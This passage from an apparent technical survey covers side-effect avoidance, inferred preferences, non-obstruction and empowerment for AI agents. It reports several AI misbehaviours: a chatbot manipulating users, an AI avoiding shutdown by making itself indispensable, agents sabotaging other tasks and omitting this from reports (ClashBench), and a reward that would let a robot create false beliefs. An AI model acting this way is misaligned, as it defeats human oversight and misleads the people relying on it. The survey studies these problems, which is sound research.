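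With billions of states, random reward functions over the whole grid would have taken far too long to learn. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single learned one. A neural network trained on 100,000 steps of random play learned to compress the agent's view into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. A second network spent 1 million steps learning how well the agent could pursue it. The agent then trained on its real task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

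| SafeLife task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

This was a real advance at the time, but the results were uneven. Replacing the learned auxiliary reward with a random projection of the screen cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells, but only slightly in the others. A simple penalty on every changed cell protected the green patterns better in two of the tasks where nothing else was moving, but agents trained with it earned less task reward, and usually none in the task with yellow cells. Adding random goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, using more than two auxiliary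 rewards made the results worse, and the researchers could not explain why. They also scored the agents on the same levels used for training.

The single number was not an estimate of anybody's goal. The researchers suspect that it worked because destroying a pattern lowers the agent's prospects for a wide range of goals, so the damage can be measured with almost any one of them. This is a good reason to use random goals to discourage breakage. But a random goal is as likely to favour a broken vase as an intact one. The agent is penalised for breaking the vase only because it could still break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one. Random goals therefore don't show whether people want a change, or how many visitors come to build and how many to read.

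### Lists, records and language models

A designer who knows roughly what people do in a place can write the goals down. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few goals related to the task would be enough to make an agent cautious when it can't see its whole situation. Their example is an agent that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. If the designer keeps what the agent learned as auxiliary goals, the agent will be penalized for chipping a vase or damaging equipment, without anyone having to list those accidents. But the designer has to think of the right goals, because a goal missing from the list may get no protection.

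The weights could come from data on people, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest gathering by observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing. But a record of past visitors only shows what they did with the options they had. Suppose the storeroom was locked for most of last year, so 80% of the recorded visitors came to read. With the weights in the last row of the first table, a robot with α₂ = 8 keeps the key, so the storeroom stays locked and next year's record contains even more readers.

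A designer could also ask a language model what the next person in a workshop might want. This produces a long and plausible list in seconds, but it assumes that text about workshops describes the people who use this one. The weights also depend, again, on how the goals are described. If the model lists six kinds of woodwork and one kind of reading, equal weights give w = 6/7, and the thresholds fall to 2.3 and 4.7. The designer can ask for probabilities instead, but would need data on actual visitors to check them.

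*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes, and measures in bits how much information the score contains about what its designer really wants. Under the paper's conditions, a safe score needs an impractically large number of bits, and the data used to build the score must contain at least that many. In its model, an agent that optimizes a random reward function does far worse than one that acts at random, because the optimizer is competent enough to rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

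Attainable utility preservation uses random functions more safely, since the agent only preserves its ability to pursue them and never tries to maximize them. A considerate reward, however, is itself a fixed score for outcomes. If the conditions Marklund and colleagues describe hold, a better goal distribution alone is unlikely to make a very capable agent safe. They conclude that designers who use such objectives have to limit the agent's capabilities.

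### Goals inferred from how people left a room

Most places where a robot will work already show what people want, because people have arranged them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on this observation. In their example, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time, and it sees only how she left things. A vase in the middle of the room is intact. Alice probably cared about it, since many ways of crossing the room would have broken it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a carpet lies on one route to a goal. If nobody has walked on it, people must have been avoiding it.

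The algorithm describes a state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is θ · f(s), where θ holds a weight for each feature. It also assumes that Alice usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she would leave the room in the observed state s₀ is then:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ), summed over every past that could have led to s₀

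The algorithm looks for the weights θ that are most probable given s₀ and a prior over the weights. The robot then optimizes Alice's inferred reward plus λ times its own task reward.

One test shows what this adds to a penalty on irreversible change. A toy train stops running unless somebody gives it a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. The robot's task reward is only for being at a purple door. When the robot arrives, one of the two batteries is gone and the train is running, so it infers that Alice wants the train to run. It delivers the other battery and otherwise stays at the door. Relative reachability failed this test because it penalizes using up a battery, which is irreversible.

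The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. The robot did better when it knew less about where Alice had started. If it treated every starting position as equally likely, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase.

The assumed value of T matters too. If it is too small, Alice's few actions could have served many goals, and the robot learns little. If it is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid but misjudges what Alice wants done. For example, if she picked two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it would conclude that she didn't care much about apples. The algorithm would also miss some preferences entirely. It would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because they didn't put it there.

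Shah and his co-authors gave the robot hand-written features and an exact model of how the room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned versions. Its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in the physics simulator MuJoCo after seeing a single state from an agent performing it.

For protecting bystanders, a further difficulty is that the method produces one best guess about a past person, while a considerate reward needs a distribution over future ones. Shah and colleagues describe a variant that samples many possible values of θ, which would provide a distribution, but they found it noisy and slow. Still, their approach suits the workshop key well. A key on its hook suggests that earlier users wanted it there, whatever they were making. The evidence gets worse once the robot has worked there for a month, because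 by then the robot has arranged much of the room itself. (A robot can also learn by watching people act, which the section on assistance games covers.)

### Putting goals on one scale

Rewards on different scales remain a problem even when the probabilities are right. Suppose the designer scores building and reading from 0 to 1 but scores repairs by the money they save, up to 100. With equal probabilities, repairs carry 98% of the total weight, and the robot walks to the hook at any coefficient above 0.12.

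The usual remedy is to give every goal the same range of rewards. Krakovna and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Turner and colleagues draw every reward between 0 and 1. Both groups can do this because they invented the goals themselves. The scale in attainable utility preservation only corrects for changes that affect every auxiliary reward equally. Multiplying all of them by 100 changes nothing, but multiplying only one by 100 still lets that one dominate.

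Another problem is that adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards shrinks the penalty, because it raises the scale the penalty is divided by but doesn't affect the changes in prospects. Turner and colleagues prove that the constant has no effect if the designer instead divides by the penalty for some mild action.

When the value functions come from real people, a designer could stretch each one to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best:

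normalized V(s) = ( V(s) − lowest V ) / ( highest V − lowest V )

Stretching can make a trivial preference count as a serious one. Suppose the key rattles on its hook, so the reader values that outcome at 0.99 and the other two at 1. Before stretching, this only moves the threshold for using the hook from 6 to 6.06. After stretching, the reader values the hook at 0 and the shelf and pocket at 1. The hook and the shelf now both average 2/3, and because the shelf takes less effort, the robot never uses the hook at any coefficient. Dividing each value function by its standard deviation across outcomes also inflates small preferences. To avoid this, the designer has to judge how much the rattle matters compared with somebody's repair, which can't be determined from the value functions alone.

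### No worse off for any goal

Probabilities and scales matter because an average trades one goal against another. In 2020 Alex Turner, the lead author of the attainable-utility papers, proposed a condition called non-obstruction that avoids such trades. The designer chooses a set of goals. For each goal P in the set, V(P) is the value that a person could attain if they pursued P as well as they are able. An AI is non-obstructive for the set if:

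V(P | AI on) ≥ V(P | AI off), for every goal P in the set

Suppose the key would hang on its hook if the robot weren't there. A robot that returns it to the hook passes, but one that puts it on the shelf fails, because a builder's chance of success is then lower than it would otherwise have been. Splitting "read" into two goals, making reading more likely or scoring repairs in money doesn't change this result, because each inequality concerns only one goal.

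The main objection is that the condition forbids almost every action when the set of goals is wide. If the robot cuts a board, anyone who wanted that board at full length is worse off. Someone who wants no AI ever switched on is worse off whatever the AI does. The condition also blocks trades that most people would welcome. It rules out an action that lowers one goal's score by 1 point and raises a hundred others by 10 points each, but allows one that raises a single score by 1 point and leaves the rest unchanged. Even useful advice can fail if it leads people to hedge between two goals and do slightly worse on one of them.

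One reply is to allow a small margin, such as requiring only that people keep 98% of the value they could have attained without the AI. The robot could then take a board from a full rack but not the last one. But the margin brings back part of the scale problem. A fall from 1 to 0.5 fails the test, but if the designer adds 100 to every value of that goal, the fall is from 101 to 100.5 and passes. Small losses can also add up across systems. If people switch on 50 AIs in turn and each takes 2% of what was left, they end up with about 36% of the original value.

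The designer can also leave far-fetched goals out of the set, which requires judging which goals count but still no probabilities. Turner says he meant non-obstruction as a way to think about why people want an AI they can correct, not as a rule for an AI to compute. With such an AI, designers who got their goals slightly wrong can still steer towards what they want. This defence answers the complaint that the condition is impractical, but the workshop robot's designer still has no objective to use.

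*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines the condition for a model of shutdown in which an AI acts, a person either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI acts again. The definition uses a list of utility functions, each paired with how the person would behave if they had it. The AI's policy is non-obstructive if, for every pair on the list, the person's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the AI shut down at its second step whatever the person chose.

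An AI is obedient if it is certain to shut down when asked. A person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, it has a higher expected utility than letting the AI continue. Carey and Everitt's main theorem is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of goals and behaviour that preserves vigilance. One direction is simple to prove. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop and it does, and otherwise continuing is at least as good. For the other direction, they show that if an AI might disobey or let vigilance lapse, there is some goal for which this is arbitrarily bad.

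One example is a chatbot that works well for the goals it expects users to have but is still obstructive. It manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Users get the outcome they wanted, with an average utility of 1/2 compared with 0 for shutdown, but a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey gets −1.

The theorem partly answers the objection about wide sets. An AI that obeys a vigilant person can be non-obstructive for a great many goals without knowing which one the person has, because the person decides when it should stop. However, this requires the person to supervise the AI constantly.

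Carey and Everitt also point out a gap that lets an AI avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the workshop robot keeps the only key but opens the storeroom for anyone who asks. If it shuts down, everyone is locked out, so letting it continue is better for builders and repairers and no worse for readers. The gap arises because the comparison begins after the robot has taken the key. To close it, Carey and Everitt add a requirement they call caution. Under this requirement, shutting the AI down must leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

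The theorem offers bystanders less protection than users. Someone who reaches the workshop after the robot has left can't ask it to stop, and may not know it was there. A bystander's protection depends on which goals the designer chose and how well the robot predicts the bystander's ability to achieve each one.

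## Measuring what another agent can reach with its own abilities

The workshop table gives the high shelf even odds because only some visitors can reach it. Suppose the robot is tall and fills in the table based on what it could do itself if it came back without the key. The shelf then scores 1 for all three goals, the same as the hook, and takes two fewer steps. With equal probabilities, the robot uses the shelf at any coefficient above 1.5 and never returns the key to the hook. Raising the coefficient doesn't help, because it multiplies prospects that are already wrong.

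The remedy is to compute reachability from the other agent's actions. If Aᵢ is the set of actions that agent i can take, then:

Rᵢ(x; y) = the largest expected γ^N for getting from x to y using only actions in Aᵢ

The robot's action set includes taking the key off the high shelf, but a short visitor's does not. Suppose either of them could open the storeroom in two steps with the key on its hook. Moving the key to the shelf leaves the robot's value at 0.81 but lowers the visitor's to 0. Action sets can also reflect permissions. In the mail-room experiment, the acting agent can enter every room, but only two of the five other agents can get the key if it is left in Room 1. If the acting agent counted only its own abilities, it would have no reason to carry the key any further.

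The agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimates another agent's reward by working out what it would receive itself if the two swapped positions. This solves only part of the problem, because the agent imagines being in the other's position but with its own abilities. A tall robot that imagines standing where a short visitor stands could wrongly conclude that the visitor can reach a high shelf.

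### Four kitchens

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two ways of measuring in four kitchen scenarios, where one agent prepares a meal and another then uses the kitchen. An agent loses 1 point for every action, and both caring coefficients are 1. The self-measuring agent gets a bonus based on the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, without its baseline. It considers the next agent's task but assumes it will do the task itself. Without discounting, the two bonuses have the same form and differ only in whose abilities they measure.

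The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next one, beyond what each would need if it began from the starting state and considered only itself.

| Scenario | No bonus | Bonus from own abilities | Bonus from the next agent's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
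| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, leaving the fridge door open ruins the remaining ingredients, and closing it takes one step. In Cookies, the acting agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps of preheating. The agents have the same abilities in Salad, and in both scenarios the self-measuring agent does exactly as well as the considerate one.

In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. The acting agent needs only one step of cleaning, but the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. If the acting agent measures only what it could do itself, it cleans the kitchen without disinfecting it, and the next agent can't cook. In Salt, the acting agent is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. A lower shelf would be just as easy for the tall agent, but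 it has no reason to prefer one if it considers only its own abilities.

The doll experiment shows the same bias. An agent that measures reachability by its own abilities leaves the doll at its own entrance, where it could easily get the doll if it came back.

In all four kitchens, the considerate agent knew the next agent's value function, including the allergy. A real robot can see how tall somebody is but not what they are allergic to. Suppose one visitor in 50 has the allergy, and success counts as 1. Disinfecting takes one more step than cleaning, so under the expected form the robot disinfects only if the coefficient is above 50. Under the worst-case form, a coefficient above 2 is enough.

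### Goals out of reach and plans that stop working

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply the same idea to symbolic planning. A state is a list of the facts that are true, such as "the key is on the hook". An action can be taken only when its preconditions are true, and it always makes the same facts true and the same facts false. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes every fact in the goal true. The designer needs to know what goals people might have, but not how much they value them.

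The planning paper defines side effects at three levels:

- A fluent side effect is a fact that the plan changed although the goal didn't call for it ("fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change).
- A goal side effect concerns a goal and an agent. The agent could have reached the goal with its own actions before the plan, and afterwards it can't.
- A policy side effect concerns a goal and a policy. Following the policy would have led to the goal before the plan, and afterwards it doesn't.

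The designer lists the goal-agent pairs to protect and gives each a weight w. A plan's score is the total weight of the pairs it spoils:

score = Σ w(G, i) · [1 if agent i can no longer reach G, otherwise 0]

A goal-preserving plan minimizes the score, and a policy-preserving plan minimizes the corresponding sum over goal-policy pairs. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent comes next with a particular goal, a goal-preserving plan minimizes the chance that the next agent's goal is blocked. The weights can also express how important it is to keep a goal available, even if no agent is expected to choose it.

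The paper's main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and one good plan cleans cells so that the tree and the fountain stay reachable, but the raccoon has to find a new path. That plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects. The best plan for preserving policies has only one policy side effect, so it also keeps two goals reachable, because a goal is reachable whenever a known route to it still works.

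### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues rewrite each problem so that a plan's cost equals its side-effect score. Existing planning programs, which search for the lowest-cost plan, can then search for the plan with the lowest side-effect score.

For fluent side effects, the acting agent reaches its goal, and a special action ends its turn. The planner must then sign off every fact outside the goal, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed and no penalty for the others.

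For policy side effects, the planner signs off goal-policy pairs instead. Each policy comes from a stored plan, and the method works backwards from the goal to find the conditions under which the last action would succeed, then the last two, and so on. Suppose a builder's plan is to take the key from the hook, unlock the storeroom and fetch timber. Provided the timber is there, the plan works if the key is on the hook, the builder already has the key, or the storeroom is open. If the plan would still work when the robot finishes, signing off the pair adds no penalty. Otherwise it adds a penalty of w. If the robot leaves the key on the bench, the builder's plan fails, although the builder could easily get the timber another way.

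Goal side effects have no stored plan to check, so the planner has to find one. It saves a copy of the state in which the acting agent finished. For each pair, it restores that copy and tries to reach the goal using the other agent's actions. If it succeeds, the sign-off adds nothing to the plan's total, and if it fails, the sign-off adds w. The technical appendix to *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* proves that the plan with the lowest total for each rewritten problem begins with a plan that has the lowest possible score for the original problem.

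Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck and on versions of three standard planning domains. In these domains, aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles that nobody can stand on afterwards, and hoists move crates into depots. Each aircraft, robot or hoist is a separate agent. The totals below cover ten problems, with every weight set to 1:

| | Ordinary planning | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
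|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies broken, out of 52 | 40 | 33 | 11 | – |
| Goals made unreachable, out of 27 | 6 | 4 | – | 1 |
| Planning time per problem | 0.4–0.5 s | 6–20 s | 5–10 s | 14–97 s |

Changing fewer facts is a weak form of protection. The fluent-preserving truck changed 13 facts instead of 17 but still blocked all three animal goals. In one of the tile problems, the fluent-preserving plan changed only two facts, compared with six for the ordinary plan, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

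Klassen and colleagues caution that the counts depend heavily on the domain. The times also leave out the rewriting step, which took about 18 seconds for the aircraft problems. Adding irrelevant duplicates to triple the number of objects in one storage problem raised the rewriting time from about 1 second to about 50. The method protects only the next goal somebody pursues, not a sequence of goals.

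### What people could do and what they will do

In the ten problems, ordinary planning broke over three quarters of the policies but blocked under a quarter of the goals. The tile-painting robots broke all 16 stored plans but left seven of eight goals reachable. A designer therefore has to decide whether to measure what people could do if they acted optimally or what they will do given their habits. Value functions require the same choice, since they can assume either the best policy available to a person or the one that person follows.

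Assuming perfect play overstates what people can reach. Some sequence of digits opens any combination lock, so if a robot changed the combination without telling anyone, this measure would show no loss. A measure based on fixed habits can understate what people can reach. If a robot moves the hook a metre closer to the door, it breaks the routine of anyone who walks to the old spot without looking around. This measure also leaves out new options that people would soon learn to use. Still, there is good reason to protect habits because, as Klassen and colleagues point out, doing so spares people the effort of making a new plan.

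A model of imperfect planning falls between the two. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who replan as they act, and infers their goals even from failed attempts and backtracking. In the workshop, such a person might find the hook empty, search for a minute and give up. A key on the bench would then be worth nearly as much as a key on the hook, and a key in another building would be worth nothing.

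Software agents already break plans that are under way. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed a resource another task was using, such as a graphics processor, disk space or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. In one example, an agent clears a downloads folder to make room and deletes a large file that another agent has just downloaded. The other agent can still reach its goal by downloading the file again, but its plan has failed.

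In 31.9% of the runs where an agent succeeded at the other task's expense, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final report, so the user lacked information needed to repair the damage.

### What people know

In their 2023 paper on epistemic side effects, Klassen and colleagues extended the considerate reward to cover what people know. People act on what they have observed, so the state alone does not determine their prospects. The extended reward therefore uses V(h, s′) instead of V(s′), where h is everything the person has observed of the robot's work and s′ is the state. The person's actions follow from h, and s′ determines what happens when they take them.

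The researchers tested this in a kitchen where a person can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't see the robot at work. The cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and can leave them in either. It gives equal probability to the person wanting utensils or dishes. The table shows the points the person loses because of what the robot did:

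| Case | No bonus | Bonus, assuming the person sees everything | Bonus, using what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: wants the dishes, checks only one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three cases, the robot without a bonus leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the person sees everything moves it all to the right-hand cupboard, which is fewer steps away for someone who knows where to look. Only the robot that accounts for the person's view puts each item back where it was, and it loses 4 points by doing so.

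Case C also tests a wrong model of the person's habits, since the robot expects them to try the second cupboard. Returning things to their usual place still works. The robot that assumes full sight avoids harm only because the person happens to want dishes. If the person had wanted the utensils, they would have found the corner cupboard empty and given up.

In case D, the robot's shortest path knocks over the sign. The floor is just as wet without the sign, but the person no longer knows it and slips. The considerate robot walks around the sign. In case E, the person sees food through an open cupboard door but can't see that it has expired, so they eat it and get sick. The considerate robot closes the door.

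Case E is uncomfortable because the robot helps the person by keeping them ignorant. The reward counts only the person's expected return, so it has no term for honesty or false beliefs. A robot with this reward would leave a harmless false belief alone, and would create one if that helped. Klassen and colleagues suggest that explicit models of belief could make it possible to penalize false beliefs directly, but they note that people don't object to some false beliefs, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

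### An unlocked door

Suppose the workshop robot keeps the key but leaves the storeroom unlocked, which takes no extra effort. Every visitor can then physically get timber, but suppose three quarters of them see the empty hook, assume the door is locked and don't try it. The chances of success for building and repairing are then 1/4 each, and the average over the three goals is 1/2. Leaving a note on the hook takes the robot 1 step and raises the average to 1, so it is worth doing at any coefficient above 2. A robot that ignores what visitors know never writes the note, because it already scores all three goals as 1 when the door is unlocked.

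Game theorists handle this by requiring a player who cannot tell two situations apart to act the same way in both (*Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, 2019). Under this rule, changing the combination on a lock does reduce what the visitor can reach, because the visitor would need one sequence of digits that worked for every possible combination.

A visitor who doesn't know that the door is unlocked still has a strategy that works: trying the handle. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) distinguishes having a winning strategy from knowing that it wins. Someone standing in the workshop can try the handle in a second, but someone who lives an hour away may not make the trip without knowing that the door is unlocked.

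Telling people what they need to know is often the easiest way to restore an option. The robot planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) tracks the robot's beliefs and the person's separately. It plans messages to correct only the false beliefs that matter for the task.

### What the designer has to find out

Each measure requires more information about the other agent than the one above it:

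| What the robot protects | What its designer must know about the other agent |
|---|---|
| Facts as they were | Nothing |
| Goals the agent could reach | Possible goals, and which actions the agent can take |
| Policies that work | Possible goals, and how the agent usually pursues them |
| Prospects given what the agent knows | All of this, plus what the agent observes and how it reacts |

Observers can judge some abilities by sight. *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances* (Creem-Regehr, Gagnon and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments in which people judged what others could physically do. Participants estimated another person's standing reach almost perfectly, scaling it to that person's body instead of their own. Jumping was harder to judge from size alone. Estimates of how high someone could jump and reach improved after participants watched that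 person lift something, which involves similar forces, but not after they watched a torso twist.

People also make the tall robot's mistake when they lack information. In one experiment, observers who had walked around wearing ankle weights lowered their estimates of how high they could jump, and also of how high somebody without weights could. A robot could start from body size and permissions, then update its estimate of Aᵢ as it watches the person move. For an allergy it would have to ask, or allow for several possible action sets. (A later section deals with the cost of getting these estimates wrong.)

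Beliefs are harder to learn because they are hidden and because different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a method for inferring both together. The method assumes that people tend to choose actions that seem to take little effort given their goal and beliefs, then searches for the combinations of goal and belief that best explain what they did.

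For example, suppose two thirds of visitors want something from the unlocked storeroom, and a quarter know that it is open, whether or not they want anything. Visitors who want something and know the door is open go in, and everybody else walks past. If a robot assumes that all visitors know, it concludes that anyone who walks past wanted nothing. If it correctly assumes that only a quarter know, it concludes that there is a 60% chance that such a person wanted something.

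Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation, but tests from the first half of 2026 gave poor results. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that most leading models performed close to chance at tracking what characters knew and predicting what they would do. Some errors come from misunderstanding the physical situation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that have trouble inferring that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is inside. A kitchen robot must make similar inferences about open and closed cupboards.

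*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models could answer questions about a partner's knowledge and whether they could take that knowledge into account when acting. In simulated homes, agents with different private information had to complete tasks together using a limited number of messages. On the harder half of the tasks, seven models answered about 45% of the questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three attempts. The researchers had built those tasks mostly from examples that then-current models failed. On the standard half, the most reliable model completed 22.5% of tasks in all three attempts. The models tested, including GPT-5.4, are older than the strongest ones now available, so the gap between answering and acting may have narrowed.

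## Counting reachable states, empowerment and goal attainment

A designer who doesn't know what the next visitor will want can still try to leave them as much choice as possible. The simplest measure of choice is the number of situations the visitor could reach.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helper agents to increase the choice of another agent, the leader. They define three measures. S is the leader's state n steps from now, and the probabilities p(s) follow from the leader's own policy:

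Discrete choice = the number of states s with p(s) above 0

Entropic choice = H(S) = − Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s)

Immediate choice = the entropy of the leader's next action

The entropy H measures how unpredictable something is. It is 0 bits if only one state is possible and log₂ k bits if k states are equally likely. Discrete choice ignores the probabilities, so a state that the leader reaches once in a million tries counts as much as one it reaches half the time. Immediate choice is a simpler substitute for entropic choice one step ahead, and the two are equal if each action leads with certainty to a different state.

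The state also includes the helper's position, so a helper could raise the entropy just by moving unpredictably. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the entropy that remains once the helper's actions are known.

In one of their tests, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. In another, the apple lies in a dead end and the helper only has to keep out of the way. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choice did the right thing in both. With a short horizon, it could block the entrance to the dead end because the leader would have little choice inside, and this kept the leader from the apple.

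The larger tests used immediate choice because it takes little computation. In a foraging game, the leader did about as well with a helper trained on immediate choice as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when its helpers were trained on immediate choice than when they shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the leader's immediate choice changes at every step, while its reward changes mainly when somebody catches it.

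### Empowerment

Counting states and measuring their entropy both treat chance as choice. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already proposed a measure that separates the two, in *Empowerment* (2005):

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent perceives afterwards. H(S | A) is the entropy of S that remains once the actions are known, so subtracting it leaves the part of the variety in S that the agent's actions account for. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the most information a sender can get through a noisy line, with the actions as the message here.

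Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. A survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also titled *Empowerment*, compares it to owning a corkscrew, since most people would rather have one than not, even with no bottle to open.

The table compares the measures for a visitor who is standing in the workshop doorway and can stay there, go to the bench, go to the reading chair or go into the storeroom. If the storeroom is locked, trying to enter it leaves the visitor in the doorway. The last column is for someone in a lift that has broken buttons and stops at one of four floors at random.

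| One step ahead | Storeroom locked | Storeroom unlocked | Broken lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy, if the person acts at random | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

With the storeroom locked, a visitor who acts at random ends up in the doorway half the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Empowerment is calculated for the best mix of actions, which reaches the three places equally often and gives log₂ 3 bits. In the lift, the person's actions don't affect the outcome, so empowerment is 0, although the other two measures are as high as for the unlocked storeroom.

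### Cheaper estimates, and what they assume about people

Empowerment takes a lot of computation. Four actions and 12 steps already give about 17 million action sequences, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on those sequences. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) replaced empowerment with a quantity that is much easier to compute. Their assistant simulates a few runs of random actions from the current state and computes the variance of the final states.

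This works as a stand-in only if random disturbances are small compared with the effects of actions and about the same size everywhere. The variance also depends on distance. Suppose the bench is 1 metre to the left of the doorway, the chair 1 metre to the right and the storeroom 4 metres to the right. Unlocking the storeroom raises the variance from 0.5 to 3.5. If the storeroom were 8 metres away, the variance would rise to 12.5, although the visitor could reach the same four places.

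Du and colleagues first tested assistance based on empowerment in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and the assistant can move the blocks. In the harder starting position, an assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from a large set of candidates succeeded in 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. An assistant that computed empowerment directly always succeeded. But goal inference also always succeeded when there were only two candidate goals and one was right, and the person then needed 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

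They then tested the variance measure in an automatic copilot that helped each of 20 people fly a simulated lunar lander. Participants landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included the variance, and in 17% when it didn't. The copilot mainly helped by keeping the craft stable. When the researchers gave the variance too much weight, however, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept many final positions reachable but prevented the pilot from landing.

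Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, compared state counting, entropy, the variance and an approximation of empowerment, and computed all four as if the user acted at random. They call this a worst-case assumption for an assistant that doesn't know how the user behaves. (Their main finding, that helping a user in this way can harm bystanders, belongs to a later section.)

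Assuming random behaviour is a problem because a random walker rarely reaches any particular destination. If a destination takes ten specific moves, with four choices each time, random actions lead there about once in a million tries, whereas somebody who wants to go there can simply make those moves. Measures that rely on a sample of random runs will therefore usually miss the destination.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the person's actual behaviour instead. Their measure, effective empowerment, has no maximum in it:

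effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ · [ H(s⁺ | sₜ) − H(s⁺ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state some random number of steps later. The bracketed term is how much knowing the person's action helps to predict the future. To estimate it, the researchers train neural networks to tell which future states really followed a given moment. One network is given the person's action and another isn't, and the assistant's reward is the difference between their scores.

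In the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues paired this assistant with a simulated cook trained by imitation. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the variance measure. The new assistant also did best in the other two kitchens. They did not test it with real people.

They also proved that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The theorem assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, that they are more likely to take better actions, and that γ is close enough to 1. It also assumes that the person's reward function is drawn from a uniform distribution, so the guarantee brings back the problems of equal weights, even though the assistant needs no list of goals.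 Raising the guaranteed minimum also doesn't necessarily raise the reward the person gets.

The drawback of using actual behaviour is that the measure can miss options that people don't currently use. A visitor who always heads for the reading chair has an effective empowerment of 0, whether or not the storeroom is locked. Even a visitor who tries the storeroom half the time and the chair half the time gets 1 bit in both cases, at least over a single step, because standing outside a locked door is a different outcome from sitting in a chair, and the measure doesn't take into account which outcome the visitor wanted.

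### Influence over things nobody cares about

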